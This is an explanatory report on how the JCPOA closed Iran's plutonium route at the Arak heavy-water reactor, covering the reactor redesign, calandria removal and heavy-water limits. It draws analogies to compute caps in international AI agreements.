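# Closing the plutonium route at Arak, and closing parallel routes in AI agreements

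## Two routes to a nuclear weapon, and several to a powerful AI model

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) is the nuclear agreement that Iran reached in Vienna on 14 July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the European Union taking part. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the other parties lifted sanctions. The best-known limits are on how many uranium centrifuges Iran could run and how much enriched uranium it could keep. A shorter set of provisions deals with plutonium, the other material that can power a bomb, and centres on an unfinished reactor near the city of Arak. The negotiators needed both sets because a state limited in only one material can turn to the other.

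Proposals for states to limit the most powerful AI models face a similar difficulty. Most would restrict the computing power used to train a model, but computing power is only one of the things that make a model capable.

In this report, a route is a way of reaching a weapon, or an AI capability, that depends on different inputs from the other ways. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, plans its work around a close equivalent, the "acquisition path". Its safeguards glossary defines this as a sequence of steps by which a state could acquire enough material for a weapon. IAEA analysts try to map every technically plausible path, whatever they think of the state's intentions.

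### The two bomb materials

A nuclear explosive needs a material whose atoms split when struck by a neutron and release more neutrons, allowing a chain reaction to spread through a large enough lump in about a millionth of a second. The usual materials are highly enriched uranium and plutonium, neither of which occurs naturally in usable form. Making them is still the main technical obstacle to getting a bomb, according to the *Global Fissile Material Report 2022* by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of arms-control experts.

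The uranium route requires an enrichment plant. Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction, and only 0.7 percent is uranium-235, which can. The two isotopes are chemically almost identical, so a plant has to separate them by weight, which differs by about one percent. A gas centrifuge spins a uranium gas so fast that it presses against the wall with more than 100,000 times the force of gravity. The heavier molecules concentrate slightly towards the wall, and the operator draws off the lighter gas and feeds it to the next machine. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so plants link hundreds of them in cascades. The IAEA defines highly enriched uranium as containing 20 percent or more uranium-235, and weapon builders typically want 90 percent or more.

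Most of the work of enriching uranium for a bomb comes at the low percentages. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. At 3.67 percent, a level suited to reactor fuel, there are about 26, and at 20 percent there are four. A plant that makes ordinary reactor fuel has therefore already removed roughly four-fifths of the unwanted atoms, so a country with a stock of that fuel has much less enrichment left to do for a bomb.

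The plutonium route needs a reactor, and then a reprocessing plant to separate the plutonium chemically from the used fuel. It does not require enrichment.

### How a reactor makes plutonium

Inside a reactor, atoms of uranium-235 split and release two or three neutrons each. One of these has to split another uranium-235 atom to keep the reaction going. Many of the others are absorbed by uranium-238, the part of the fuel that is useless for a bomb, and gradually turn it into plutonium-239, which is excellent bomb material. A uranium-238 atom that absorbs a neutron becomes uranium-239, which decays within hours into neptunium-239 and then within days into plutonium-239.

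Some reactors make plutonium better than others. Ahmad, von Hippel and colleagues explain in *A Win-Win Solution for Iran's Arak Reactor* that if the fuel is natural uranium, virtually all the spare neutrons go into uranium-238. But a reactor fueled with natural uranium cannot run with ordinary water, which absorbs too many neutrons. It needs graphite or heavy water, which is made with deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, and slows neutrons while absorbing few of them. A state with natural uranium and enough heavy water can therefore make plutonium without centrifuges. India, Israel and Pakistan have all made weapons plutonium in reactors of this basic type, and the Arak reactor was to be of the same type.

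The longer fuel stays in the reactor, the less suitable its plutonium becomes for a bomb. A plutonium-239 atom left in the reactor may absorb another neutron. It usually splits, but Ahmad and colleagues put the chance that it becomes plutonium-240 instead at about 27 percent. Plutonium-240 causes problems for a bomb designer because it splits spontaneously. One gram emits about 900 neutrons a second, compared with 0.02 for a gram of plutonium-239. A stray neutron can start the chain reaction before the explosives have finished compressing the core, and the bomb then blows apart early and loses much of its force.

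Short irradiation limits contamination with plutonium-240. When a reactor runs steadily for a fairly short time *t*, plutonium-239 builds up in proportion to *t*. Plutonium-240 forms only from plutonium-239 that is already there, so it builds up in proportion to *t*². The ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 therefore rises in proportion to *t*, and leaving the fuel in for twice as long roughly doubles the contamination. Weapon-grade plutonium, by the American definition, contains less than 7 percent plutonium-240. In reactors built to make it, the fuel stays in for no more than four months, according to *Extracting weapon-grade plutonium from spent fuel*, a page from the French physics institute IN2P3. Each tonne of fuel then yields little plutonium, so the operator must make and reprocess far more fuel. Power stations leave their fuel in for years, and about a quarter of their plutonium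 is plutonium-240.

The French page understates the danger of such power-station plutonium by calling it inadequate for military use. The International Panel on Fissile Materials calculates that even the earliest possible misfire in a Nagasaki-type bomb would still release energy equal to about 1,000 tons of TNT, and the US Department of Energy concluded in 1997 that unsophisticated builders could use reactor-grade plutonium too. "Weapon-grade" describes what designers prefer, so plutonium below that grade is not necessarily safe.

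This plutonium can't be used in a weapon until it is separated from the spent fuel. Spent fuel (fuel that has been through a reactor) is so radioactive that people can handle it only by remote control, so a reprocessing plant has to dissolve it behind heavy shielding and extract the plutonium chemically. The standard method has been in the open literature since the 1950s, so building the plant is a bigger barrier than learning the method. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* points out that Iran did not have a reprocessing plant even before the JCPOA talks.

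### Measuring the distance to a bomb

Inspectors need a threshold for how much missing material is too much. The IAEA uses the significant quantity, which is the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". It is 8 kg for plutonium, and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. Both figures allow for losses in manufacture.

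People often mistake these numbers for the minimum needed to make a bomb. The 8 kg figure for plutonium is a planning convention with a physical basis. The Nagasaki bomb contained 6 kg, and the United States has declassified that 4 kg is enough for a more modern design. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy works with 4 kg. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, which it could hardly afford. Any change to the number therefore becomes a political fight among member states, and the budget is part of the reason it stays at 8 kg.

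Breakout time is the time a state would need to make enough material for one weapon after deciding to do so. It doesn't include the time needed to build the weapon. Other governments use it to estimate how long they would have to notice and respond. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding the JCPOA* put Iran's breakout time at two to three months under the interim restrictions of 2013, and at 12 months under the final deal.

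Both of those figures are for uranium, as are most breakout figures quoted for Iran, because its centrifuges were the quicker way to a bomb. To get plutonium for a bomb, the state must load suitable fuel, run the reactor for months, and then reprocess the fuel. The IAEA estimates that turning plutonium in irradiated fuel into finished metal parts takes one to three months, assuming the necessary plants already exist and work. A one-year breakout time for the centrifuges is therefore not evidence about the reactor.

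### From exposure to agreement

In the 1990s Iran secretly approached at least four suppliers to buy a heavy-water reactor, without success, so it set out to build one itself, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's site history, *Arak Nuclear Complex*. On 14 August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, exposed both routes when it revealed the heavy-water plant at Arak and the enrichment site at Natanz. In 2003 Iran declared the heavy-water plant and told the IAEA that it planned to build a 40-megawatt reactor, the IR-40, beside it. Construction of the reactor began in 2004.

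In 2005 France, Germany and the United Kingdom offered to help Iran get a research reactor that used ordinary water instead of heavy water and so made much less plutonium. Iran continued with its heavy-water project. In 2006 the UN Security Council ordered it to suspend both that project and enrichment, but it suspended neither. Iran kept inspectors out of the reactor site for a year from August 2008. When they returned, Iran estimated that the work was about 63 percent complete.

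Hibbs (2013) observed in *In Heavy Water* that the diplomats had been talking mostly about centrifuges, and predicted that the reactor would become the main issue as it neared completion. By then Iran had announced that the reactor would start in the third quarter of 2014, and had dropped the date a few months later without explanation. The negotiating powers also thought it credible that Israel would attack before the reactor was fuelled, since bombing a running reactor would scatter radioactive material.

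The interim agreement of November 2013 froze the Arak project for six months, and Iran promised not to separate plutonium or build a plant that could. The other powers wanted the reactor scrapped. Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, refused, but offered to change the design so that it would make less plutonium. The parties extended the freeze while they negotiated. In *The Final Deal* (2015), the full text published by the United States Institute of Peace, Iran agrees to rebuild the reactor to a new design, as Salehi had offered, and to send its spent fuel abroad, stop accumulating heavy water and do no reprocessing for 15 years.

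The uranium limits are in the deal's technical part, *Annex I*, published by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. For 10 years, Iran would use no more than 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1, for enrichment at Natanz. In July 2015 it had more than 19,000 centrifuges installed at two sites. For 15 years, it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and hold no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use, at that level. Both periods began on Implementation Day, 16 January 2016, when the limits and the sanctions relief took effect. A full 300 kg stock contains only about 7 kg of uranium-235, less than a third of a significant quantity, so Iran could not have got enough for a bomb from the stock alone. It would also have had to enrich fresh natural uranium, which would have taken time with only 5,060 slow centrifuges.

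### The same question about AI

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a developer adjusts step by step while running data through them. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a standard language model a rule of thumb gives it as

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

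One can also calculate training compute from the hardware. For example, 10,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, running for 100 days at 40 percent of their top speed, perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This method is useful for an agreement between states because an inspector who knows how many chips a site has, and how long they ran, can put an upper bound on the training done there without reading the developer's code.

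A compute cap is an agreed ceiling on training compute, or on the chips that supply it. A cap is stricter than the EU's AI Act of 2024, which uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models whose providers have extra duties but does not forbid training above it.

Most proposals focus on compute for much the same reasons that inspectors count uranium and centrifuges. More compute has generally produced more capable models. A handful of manufacturers make the advanced chips, and training a leading model takes a great many of them, with buildings and a power supply to match. Data and algorithms matter just as much, but they are information that a developer can copy in minutes and keep on a disk, so an inspector would have very little to count.

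Eight kilograms of plutonium may be a rough convention for the amount a weapon needs, but physics keeps the true minimum from falling very far below it. Nobody knows of a comparable minimum for AI, a number of operations below which a given capability is out of reach.

A compute cap would leave several other routes to the same capability open. A developer could spread one training run over many networked sites, none of them large enough to attract attention. Researchers could find better algorithms that reach the same capability with less compute, keeping the training run under the cap. And anyone with access to a powerful existing model could copy it, extend it, or train a new model on its outputs (distillation) for much less than the original training cost.

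## Redesigning the Arak reactor to make less plutonium

The amount and purity of the plutonium a reactor makes depend mostly on how much uranium-238 is in the core, the reactor's power and how long the fuel stays in. The JCPOA changed all three at Arak. Iran would still have a heavy-water research reactor there, but with half the power and about a thirtieth of the fuel.

### The original design

Iran planned for the IR-40 to produce 40 megawatts of heat (MWt). About 150 fuel assemblies, which are bundles of metal rods filled with natural uranium oxide pellets, would stand in channels inside the calandria, the vessel that holds the heavy water. Together, the assemblies would hold about 10 tonnes of uranium oxide, of which 8.7 tonnes was uranium.

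Iran said it wanted the reactor to make medical radioisotopes and to test fuels and materials. Natural uranium is a poor fuel for that work because its uranium-238 absorbs nearly all the spare neutrons, leaving few for experiments or medical targets. Designers compensate by raising the power, which requires more fuel and a bigger core and so makes still more plutonium. A large natural-uranium reactor is therefore consistent with either a research programme or a weapons programme. India's CIRUS reactor had the same power and basic design as Arak, and Ahmad and colleagues note that it made enough plutonium for about one bomb a year, on average, from 1963 to 2010.

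Iran had not released the reactor's full design, so three Norwegian researchers, Thomas Mo Willig, Cecilia Futsaether and Halvor Kippe, built a computer model of the core from descriptions in Iranian publications and simulated its operation. In *Converting the Iranian Heavy Water Reactor IR-40 to a More Proliferation-Resistant Reactor* (2012), they estimated that the reactor would produce about 10 kg of plutonium a year.

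In 2014, Ahmad and colleagues at Princeton University used the Norwegian core and calculated 7.7 kg of plutonium a year. They assumed 300 days a year at full power and fuel that stayed in the reactor for about three and a half years. Assumptions of this kind probably explain much of the gap, because fuel left in for years loses some of its plutonium as plutonium-239 atoms split. *Plutonium*, a chapter in a guide to the deal from Harvard's Belfer Center, gives a range of six to eight kilograms. All of these figures are roughly one significant quantity a year.

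Under the Princeton assumptions, the site would have held up to 50 kg of plutonium after a few years, enough for about six bombs, with about 27 kg in the cooling pool and the rest in the core. Plutonium in fuel left in the reactor for the full three and a half years would have been 21 percent plutonium-240, far too much for weapon-grade plutonium. But Iran could have unloaded the fuel after a few months, and a core with almost nine tonnes of uranium would still have yielded kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium.

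The Norwegian group also modeled enriched uranium, but only as uranium dioxide, the kind of fuel Iran already planned to use. A kilogram of oxide enriched to 3.67 percent contains almost as much uranium-238 as a kilogram of natural oxide, because the uranium is still 96 percent uranium-238. Enriched fuel helps because it can sustain a chain reaction with far less uranium in the core, and can stay there until much more of its uranium-235 has split.

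### The light-water offer

In 2014 the six powers still wanted Iran to replace the IR-40 with a light-water reactor, as the three European governments had proposed in 2005. They had good technical reasons. Ahmad and colleagues calculated that a 20-MWt light-water research reactor, with fuel enriched to 19.75 percent, would make only about 0.7 kg of plutonium a year. Such a reactor is also simple, with a small core at the bottom of a deep pool of ordinary water that cools it and shields the staff from radiation.

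Light-water reactors also work well for producing civilian isotopes. Since 1980, builders worldwide had started nine isotope-producing reactors of between 10 and 30 MWt, and eight were light-water pool reactors. The operators of OPAL, a 20-MWt reactor in Australia, planned to make 27 times as much molybdenum-99, the main medical isotope, as Iran was importing from Russia. Natural uranium cannot sustain a chain reaction in ordinary water, so Iran could not have gone back to using it in a reactor of this type.

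Iran did not dispute that light-water reactors were useful. In February 2014 it told the IAEA that it planned to build a 10 MWt one, apparently in addition to Arak. But it refused to give up the IR-40, which Salehi described as a scientific and technological achievement. Iran had also put about a decade of construction into the site.

Disagreement over the reactor complicated the talks on the interim agreement. In November 2013, France reportedly demanded that Iran shut the project down, according to Crisis Group's *Iran and the P5+1* (2014). A senior Iranian official answered that the reactor was nowhere near completion and was "not an appetiser", meaning it belonged in the talks on a final deal. A French official told Crisis Group that people had overstated France's role.

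### A smaller core in the same tank

The Princeton group looked for a design that would make as little plutonium as a light-water reactor while letting Iran keep its existing reactor. They proposed that Iran use enriched fuel and reduce the reactor's power to 20 or even 10 MWt.

They suggested uranium oxide dispersed in aluminium, rather than the solid uranium oxide the Norwegians had modelled. Iran was already making this fuel for its older research reactor in Tehran. Because the aluminium dilutes the uranium, the fuel maker can put in less uranium as the enrichment goes up, which keeps the amount of uranium-235 the same and removes most of the uranium-238.

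The calculated plutonium output of a 20-MWt core with 5 percent enriched fuel was 0.72 kg a year, down from 7.7 kg for the original design. The lower power and the enriched fuel roughly account for the drop. Halving the power halves the plutonium, to about 3.9 kg. The enriched fuel has 19 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235, instead of 140, so if plutonium fell in proportion to that ratio, the output would be about 0.5 kg. The calculated figure is higher because uranium-238 atoms partly shield one another from neutrons, so having fewer of them leaves each one more exposed. With the same fuel at 10 MWt, the output fell to 0.34 kg. With 19.75 percent fuel at 20 MWt, it was 0.18 kg.

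The redesign only slightly reduced the reactor's scientific value, because a compact core with enriched fuel has more neutrons to spare. The group estimated that a 10-MWt core with 5 percent fuel could supply as many neutrons for isotopes and research as the original 40-MWt core.

They then considered how Iran might break out using the converted reactor. It would have to make about 2,700 natural uranium fuel rods, replace the enriched fuel with them, run the reactor continuously at 40 MWt for nine months, and spend some months separating the plutonium. This would take at least a year, and inspectors would notice it early. The group cited an outside estimate that the uranium route would then have taken significantly less than six months. They concluded that a converted reactor would probably be less of a breakout threat than the centrifuges, and I see nothing in the numbers to contradict that.

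### The Algerian precedent

Algeria's Es-Salam reactor was a model for the proposal. American satellites detected China secretly building it in early 1991, and newspapers reported the discovery in April. Algeria and China said its power was 15 MWt, and China later said 10 MWt. American analysts doubted both figures because the cooling towers looked big enough for a reactor of up to 50 MWt. A reactor of that size fueled with natural uranium could have made 10 to 13 kg of plutonium a year.

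China then told the United States that the design power was 15 MWt and that the fuel would be enriched to 3 percent. From those figures, American officials calculated that the reactor would produce slightly less than 1 kg of plutonium a year. Algeria also agreed to IAEA inspections, which began in 1992, and the crisis passed.

Es-Salam shows that governments had once accepted a heavy-water reactor because of its low power and enriched fuel. It is weaker evidence that a conversion would work, since China supplied the reactor with enriched fuel from the start. The dispute was about whether the reactor matched its description, and some doubts outlasted the settlement. Burr (2007), in *1991 Controversy over Algerian Nuclear Reactor Led Washington to Seek Chinese Assistance*, found that American officials still could not explain the large cooling towers that June, and quotes a later complaint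 that Algeria had not been open enough to end suspicion. The Federation of American Scientists' *Algeria Special Weapons* puts the reactor's theoretical capacity at three to five kilograms of plutonium a year, several times the American figure. At Arak, the parties would need to settle the design in writing and let inspectors watch the construction.

### What Annex I required

Paragraphs 2 to 13 of Annex I, in the EEAS text, set out the redesign. Iran would rebuild the reactor to "minimise the production of plutonium" and to avoid making weapon-grade plutonium in normal operation. Its power could not exceed 20 MWt. These paragraphs set no end date for the redesign, whereas the limits on centrifuges do expire.

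Iran would stop building the reactor to the old design, remove the existing calandria (the reactor vessel) and fill its openings with concrete, so that the IAEA could verify that it was unusable. The calandria would stay in Iran. Iran would reuse as much of the site's other equipment as it could.

Iran also agreed to make no more natural uranium fuel for the IR-40 and to alter the production line so that it could make fuel for the new core. The IAEA would continuously monitor the existing pellets and assemblies. Iran could keep them until the new reactor was operating, and would then have to convert them to another chemical form or exchange them for ordinary natural uranium. A delay in building the new reactor would therefore leave fuel for the old one in the country.

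An attachment to Annex I sets out the conceptual design:

| | IR-40 | Redesigned core |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 40 MWt | up to 20 MWt |
| Fuel | natural uranium oxide | uranium oxide enriched to at most 3.67 percent |
| Fuel in a full core | about 10 tonnes | about 350 kg |
| Fuel assemblies | about 150 | about 78 |
| Uranium-235 in a full core | about 62 kg | about 11 kg |
| Coolant and moderator | heavy water | heavy water |

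The negotiators chose solid oxide fuel rather than the diluted fuel proposed at Princeton, and reduced the amount of uranium-238 by shrinking the core. Each new fuel assembly would have 12 thin rods containing pellets 6.5 mm across. The design also has 25 channels for irradiating isotope targets and test materials.

Iran would own the reactor and manage the project, and EEAS's *Annex III* makes it mainly responsible for paying. A working group of the other parties would help with the design and construction. According to *State Department Spokesman Mark Toner's Statement on Redesign of Iran's Arak Reactor*, the parties signed a document in November 2015 that divided up the work, and the United States agreed to review the reactor design and analyse the fuel. Annex III also offers help with light-water reactors, so Iran could have these as well as the redesigned Arak reactor.

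The other parties could check the project at several points. Iran had to submit the final design to the Joint Commission, the body of JCPOA parties that interpreted the deal and approved designs and exceptions. The Commission would aim to review it within three months, and Iran could start the deal's dispute procedure if the review took longer. The Commission also had to approve the fuel design. During construction, the IAEA would report to the working group, which would confirm that Iran was building what the Commission had approved. Inspectors would then monitor the reactor once it was running.

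These checks gave the other parties control over the design, but they also made Iran dependent on those parties. Iran had to disable the old vessel before it received sanctions relief, while the new reactor would take years of foreign cooperation.

### How much plutonium the new core would make

The design table gives about 850 g of plutonium-239 in the core at the end of a 250-day cycle, and says that this isotope makes up about 78 percent of the plutonium. The total is therefore

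850 g ÷ 0.78 ≈ 1,090 g,

or about 1.1 kg. Accumulating 8 kg would take 8 ÷ 1.09 ≈ 7.3 cycles, so Iran would need the fuel from seven or eight full cycles. That is five years of operation without a single pause, and more than seven years at one cycle a year. *Plutonium* gives "just over one kilogram" a year, which fits the slower schedule. If the reactor ran for 300 days a year, as the Princeton group assumed for its own designs, the figure would be about 1.3 kg.

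The Annex I figure of 1.1 kg of plutonium per cycle is the better one to use because the parties agreed on that design, though they described the numbers as preliminary and allowed for adjustments. Some accounts of the deal say that the reactor would make less than 1 kg a year. They may be counting only the 850 g of plutonium-239, although a bomb can use the other isotopes too. Or they may be repeating the Princeton estimate of 0.72 kg, which was for 5 percent fuel. Fuel enriched to 3.67 percent has 26 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235 instead of 19, and scaling the estimate up by that ratio gives about 1 kg.

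*Plutonium* lists as a benefit that the new reactor's plutonium would not be weapon-grade, but that depends on how long the fuel stays in the reactor, as it did for the IR-40. This is why the words "in normal operation" matter in Annex I.

With the new core, however, unloading the fuel early would be a very inefficient way to get plutonium for a weapon. To get weapon-grade plutonium, Iran would have to remove the fuel after about two to three months, when the whole core would contain perhaps 300 to 500 g of plutonium. Accumulating 8 kg would take about twenty loads of fuel, which would contain over 220 kg of uranium-235, or about nine significant quantities. A state with that much enriched uranium would do better to enrich it further in its centrifuges.

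### Fuel for Arak and the case for enrichment

The redesign would eliminate most of the plutonium, but it also gave Iran a new civilian reason to enrich uranium. The redesigned reactor would need about 310 kg of enriched uranium for every load, whereas the IR-40 would have needed none. A foreign partnership would make the first load, but under Annex I, Iran was expected to make later ones itself, with outside help.

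Ahmad and colleagues had expected this, and argued that the need was too small to justify a large enrichment programme. They calculated that about 1,300 IR-1 centrifuges could supply 5 percent fuel for a 20-MWt reactor at Arak. Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges installed at the time. Under the same assumptions about centrifuge performance, producing one load a year of the fuel described in Annex I would also take about 1,300.

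One way to cap enrichment is to work out how much fuel Iran's reactors need and allow only enough centrifuges to make it. The 2013 interim agreement tied Iran's future enrichment to its practical needs. Crisis Group reported that critics in Iran objected because the programme could shrink to irrelevance if Iran met those needs another way, such as by importing fuel.

But a cap based on need can also be very high. Bushehr, Iran's Russian-built power reactor, uses about 27 tonnes of fuel a year. If Iran had claimed the right to make that fuel itself, the same calculation would have justified more than 100,000 IR-1 centrifuges. Such a cap restrains enrichment only as long as Russia supplies Bushehr. The JCPOA ultimately allowed 5,060 centrifuges for enrichment, nearly four times as many as Arak's fuel would have required, so the reactor's needs did not set the limit.

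The light-water offer looks less attractive when enrichment is considered. According to the Princeton group, a light-water reactor of the same power would have needed twice as much enrichment capacity, and fuel enriched to 19.75 percent. If Iran had insisted on making that fuel, it would have had a continuing reason to enrich to just under 20 percent, where most of the work towards weapon-grade uranium is already done. A reactor that uses 3.67 percent fuel gave Iran no reason to exceed the deal's enrichment limit.

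A single core load of fuel would have exceeded the limit on Iran's stock of enriched uranium, which was 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, containing about 200 kg of uranium. Paragraph 59 of Annex I therefore exempts finished fuel from abroad, provided that the supplier and the Iranian authority certify it. Fuel made in Iran is exempt only if a technical group under the Joint Commission agrees that Iran could not readily turn it back into hexafluoride. The annex suggests adding impurities to the fuel to make this harder.

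Without that condition, Iran could have built up a second stock of enriched uranium and called it reactor fuel. One fresh core and a full 300 kg stock together contain less than 19 kg of uranium-235, which is below the significant quantity of 25 kg, but a few spare cores would have put the total well above that.

### Removing the calandria

Iran had to disable the old reactor vessel, the calandria, before Implementation Day. Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, told US secretary of state John Kerry on 12 January 2016 that it had been removed, and Kerry said the next day that Iran would fill it with concrete within hours, according to Al-Monitor's *Implementation Day very soon* (2016).

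Behrouz Kamalvandi, the spokesman of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said on television on 14 January that the other governments had first asked Iran to cut the vessel into pieces, not just fill it with concrete. He said Iran refused because it wanted to keep the vessel whole "as a symbol of our nuclear industry", according to the translation in MEMRI's *Iran's Atomic Energy Organization Spokesman Kamalvandi Explains What Is Being Done* (2016).

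On 16 January the IAEA confirmed that Iran had done what the deal required. The IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) records that Iran had removed the calandria and filled its openings with concrete, so that it was "not usable for a future nuclear application". Iran had also stopped making IR-40 fuel, placed the existing fuel under continuous monitoring and altered the production line. A second report with the same title, in February, found no change and noted that the calandria was still in Iran.

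Three years later Salehi seemed to contradict this. He said on television that Iran had not filled the core of the reactor with cement, and that pictures of a sealed reactor were fakes. Mosaic's *An Iranian Official Flaunts Violations of the Nuclear Deal* (2019) wrongly presents his remarks as an admission that Iran had broken the agreement. Annex I required Iran to remove the calandria and fill its openings with concrete, but not to fill the pit where it had stood, which Iran needed for the new reactor. Kamalvandi had drawn the same distinction in 2016, when he compared the work to taking the cylinder out of a door lock and filling the old cylinder.

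### Could Iran have converted it back?

Iranian officials said they could reverse the redesign. In November 2015, Kamalvandi told an Iranian audience that the redesign would set the country back two to three years, but that Iran could return to the old design in less than two years, Nuclear Engineering International reported. He said Iran had already built one core and had "all the blueprints and materials".

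Changing the fuel alone would not have been enough. In the Princeton proposal, the smaller core sat in the original vessel, so Iran could have reversed the change by loading natural uranium. The later deal was stricter in this respect. The core in Annex I has room for only about 350 kg of oxide, while the IR-40 needed 10 tonnes of natural uranium oxide to run, so Iran would have had to build and install another large calandria to run the reactor on natural uranium again.

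*Plutonium* estimates that making and installing a new core would take 1.5 to 2.5 years and would be easy for outsiders to see. Kamalvandi's figure is within that range, although he had a political reason to make the concession sound small. Iran would then have needed about nine months at full power to make enough plutonium for a bomb, and one to three months to separate it, if it already had a reprocessing plant. The total is between 2 and 3.5 years. The objection that Iran could reverse the redesign is therefore correct, but getting enough separated plutonium for a bomb this way would have taken at least twice as long as the one-year breakout time that the deal set for uranium.

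The estimate in *Plutonium* is for a reactor that has already run and become intensely radioactive, which makes any work on the core slow and dangerous. Iran would not have faced that obstacle until the new reactor started up, so the redesign would not have given its full protection before then. In the meantime, Iran would have had an empty pit, blueprints and natural uranium fuel under IAEA seal, and Salehi claimed in 2019 that it had also bought replacement equipment.

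Iran could also have tried to get more plutonium out of the new reactor without rebuilding it. It might have put natural uranium in the irradiation channels, but according to *Plutonium*, this would have added only modestly to the output and inspectors would readily have detected it. Or it might have raised the reactor's power. Israel is believed to have done this at Dimona, going from 26 MWt to at least 70 MWt. The cooling system at Arak would probably have allowed some increase, since Iran was to reuse equipment meant for a 40-MWt reactor. But doubling the power would have raised the output to only about 2.2 kg in 250 days, and would have used up the enriched fuel twice as fast.

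The redesigned reactor would still have contained 60 to 70 tonnes of heavy water, so Iran had a legitimate reason under the JCPOA to keep making it. A light-water reactor would have left Iran with no use for heavy water at Arak.

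## The 130-tonne limit on heavy water

The JCPOA let Iran keep its heavy-water plant at Arak but limited its stock of heavy water to 130 tonnes until the redesigned reactor started. Iran exceeded the limit twice in 2016, by less than a tonne each time, and diplomats argued for more than a year about how to interpret it.

### Why limit a kind of water?

Heavy water matters for weapons because it opens the plutonium route to a state that cannot enrich uranium. It is not radioactive, though, and nobody can make a bomb out of it. Chemists and medical researchers buy it for work unrelated to reactors. It is hard to obtain quickly because exporting countries control it as a nuclear good and producing tonnes of it takes a large plant, since only about one in 6,400 hydrogen atoms in ordinary water is deuterium. US State Department spokeswoman Elizabeth Trudeau (2016) said the limit was meant to ensure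 that Iran could not stockpile heavy water for a covert reactor.

Until the redesigned reactor started, the limit alone could not keep Iran from having enough heavy water for a secret second reactor. The redesigned reactor needed 60 to 70 tonnes, so Iran could hold enough to fill two such reactors at a time when it had none. If Iran had secretly built a second one, the other parties would have had to rely on inspectors noticing that the water had gone. Once the redesigned reactor was running, the limit would have fallen to 90 tonnes, including the water inside the reactor, which would have left 20 to 30 tonnes outside it.

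The limit also did not cover graphite, the alternative to heavy water. To address graphite, the deal relied on Iran's commitment in Annex I to use only light water in its future reactors.

### "Needs", "estimated" and "made available"

Paragraph 14 of Annex I, in the EEAS text, commits Iran for 15 years to make available for export all heavy water "beyond Iran's needs". Those needs are the new reactor, a zero-power reactor (a research reactor that gives off almost no heat), medical research, the production of deuterium compounds and, "where appropriate", contingency stocks. They "are estimated to be" 130 tonnes before the new reactor starts and 90 tonnes afterwards, but the paragraph does not forbid Iran to hold more than 130 tonnes.

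It is odd that Iran would need more heavy water without a reactor than with one. In *IAEA Takes a Light Touch on Iran's Heavy Water* (2016), a brief for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA inspections, linked the higher figure to the original, larger reactor, but Iran had agreed never to finish that reactor.

Under paragraph 15, Iran tells the IAEA how much heavy water it has and how much it makes, and lets inspectors check both. Neither paragraph limits production or covers a surplus that nobody wants to buy.

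The negotiators did plan for a lack of buyers for enriched uranium. David Albright and Andrea Stricker worked at the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that was neutral on the deal but critical of how the parties carried it out. Their 2016 paper, *JCPOA Exemptions Revealed*, quotes the uranium clause, which required Iran to dilute any excess over 300 kg to natural uranium or else sell and deliver it. Iran could therefore always get back under the uranium limit without a buyer. Paragraph 14, which covers heavy water, does not mention dilution, although Heinonen and others wrote as if it did.

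### Storage in Oman

*Heavy Water Loophole in the Iran Deal* (Albright and Stricker, 2016) estimates that Iran had about 180 tonnes of heavy water shortly before Implementation Day. Iran had no buyers for the roughly 50 tonnes above the limit, and did not want to dilute the excess or stop the plant.

On 14 January 2016, the Joint Commission (2016) approved a workaround in which Iran would send all its heavy water above 130 tonnes abroad before the deal took effect on Implementation Day, two days later. The water would stay there, subject to IAEA verification, "in anticipation of the expeditious sale and delivery to international buyers". Iran sent it to Oman.

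The decision's only instruction concerns a single transfer before a set date, so Iran could treat it as a one-off. But the Commission also called the decision a "common understanding" of what the deal required, which suggests a general rule that unsold surplus has to leave the country.

Outsiders could not compare these readings because the parties kept the decision confidential for most of a year. Albright and Stricker revealed the Oman arrangement in September 2016. They later reported that the Commission would publish its decisions only by consensus, and that Iran was blocking publication. On 21 December the EU sent eight documents to the IAEA for release.

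Iran first exceeded the limit a month after Implementation Day. Inspectors measured 130.9 tonnes in Iran on 17 February, and within a week Iran had shipped out another 20 tonnes, according to Newshub's *Iran 'briefly overstepped nuclear limit'* (2016). An American official quoted by the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw played down the breach, saying that the excess was under a tonne, Iran had hidden nothing, and the IAEA had verified the shipment.

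Heinonen disputed the last point. According to a footnote in the IAEA's report, inspectors would verify the shipment in future, so the agency was still relying on Iran's word. He wrote that material normally stays in the sender's inventory until someone confirms that it has arrived elsewhere. He thought Iran should have stopped making heavy water until it was back within the limit.

### The American and Russian purchases

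On 22 April 2016 the United States, which makes no heavy water, agreed to buy 32 tonnes of the water in Oman for $8.6 million, or about $270 a kilogram. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Purchases Iranian Heavy Water* (2016) quoted energy secretary Ernest Moniz as saying that American tests had found the water "perfectly good" and that the purchase would be a "statement to the world" that Iran's heavy water was for sale. In May Iran was still holding back the shipment because it was having trouble getting banks to clear payments and wanted the money first. ExchangeMonitor's *Iranian Heavy Water Arrives in U.S* (2016) reported that the water had reached Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee by early September.

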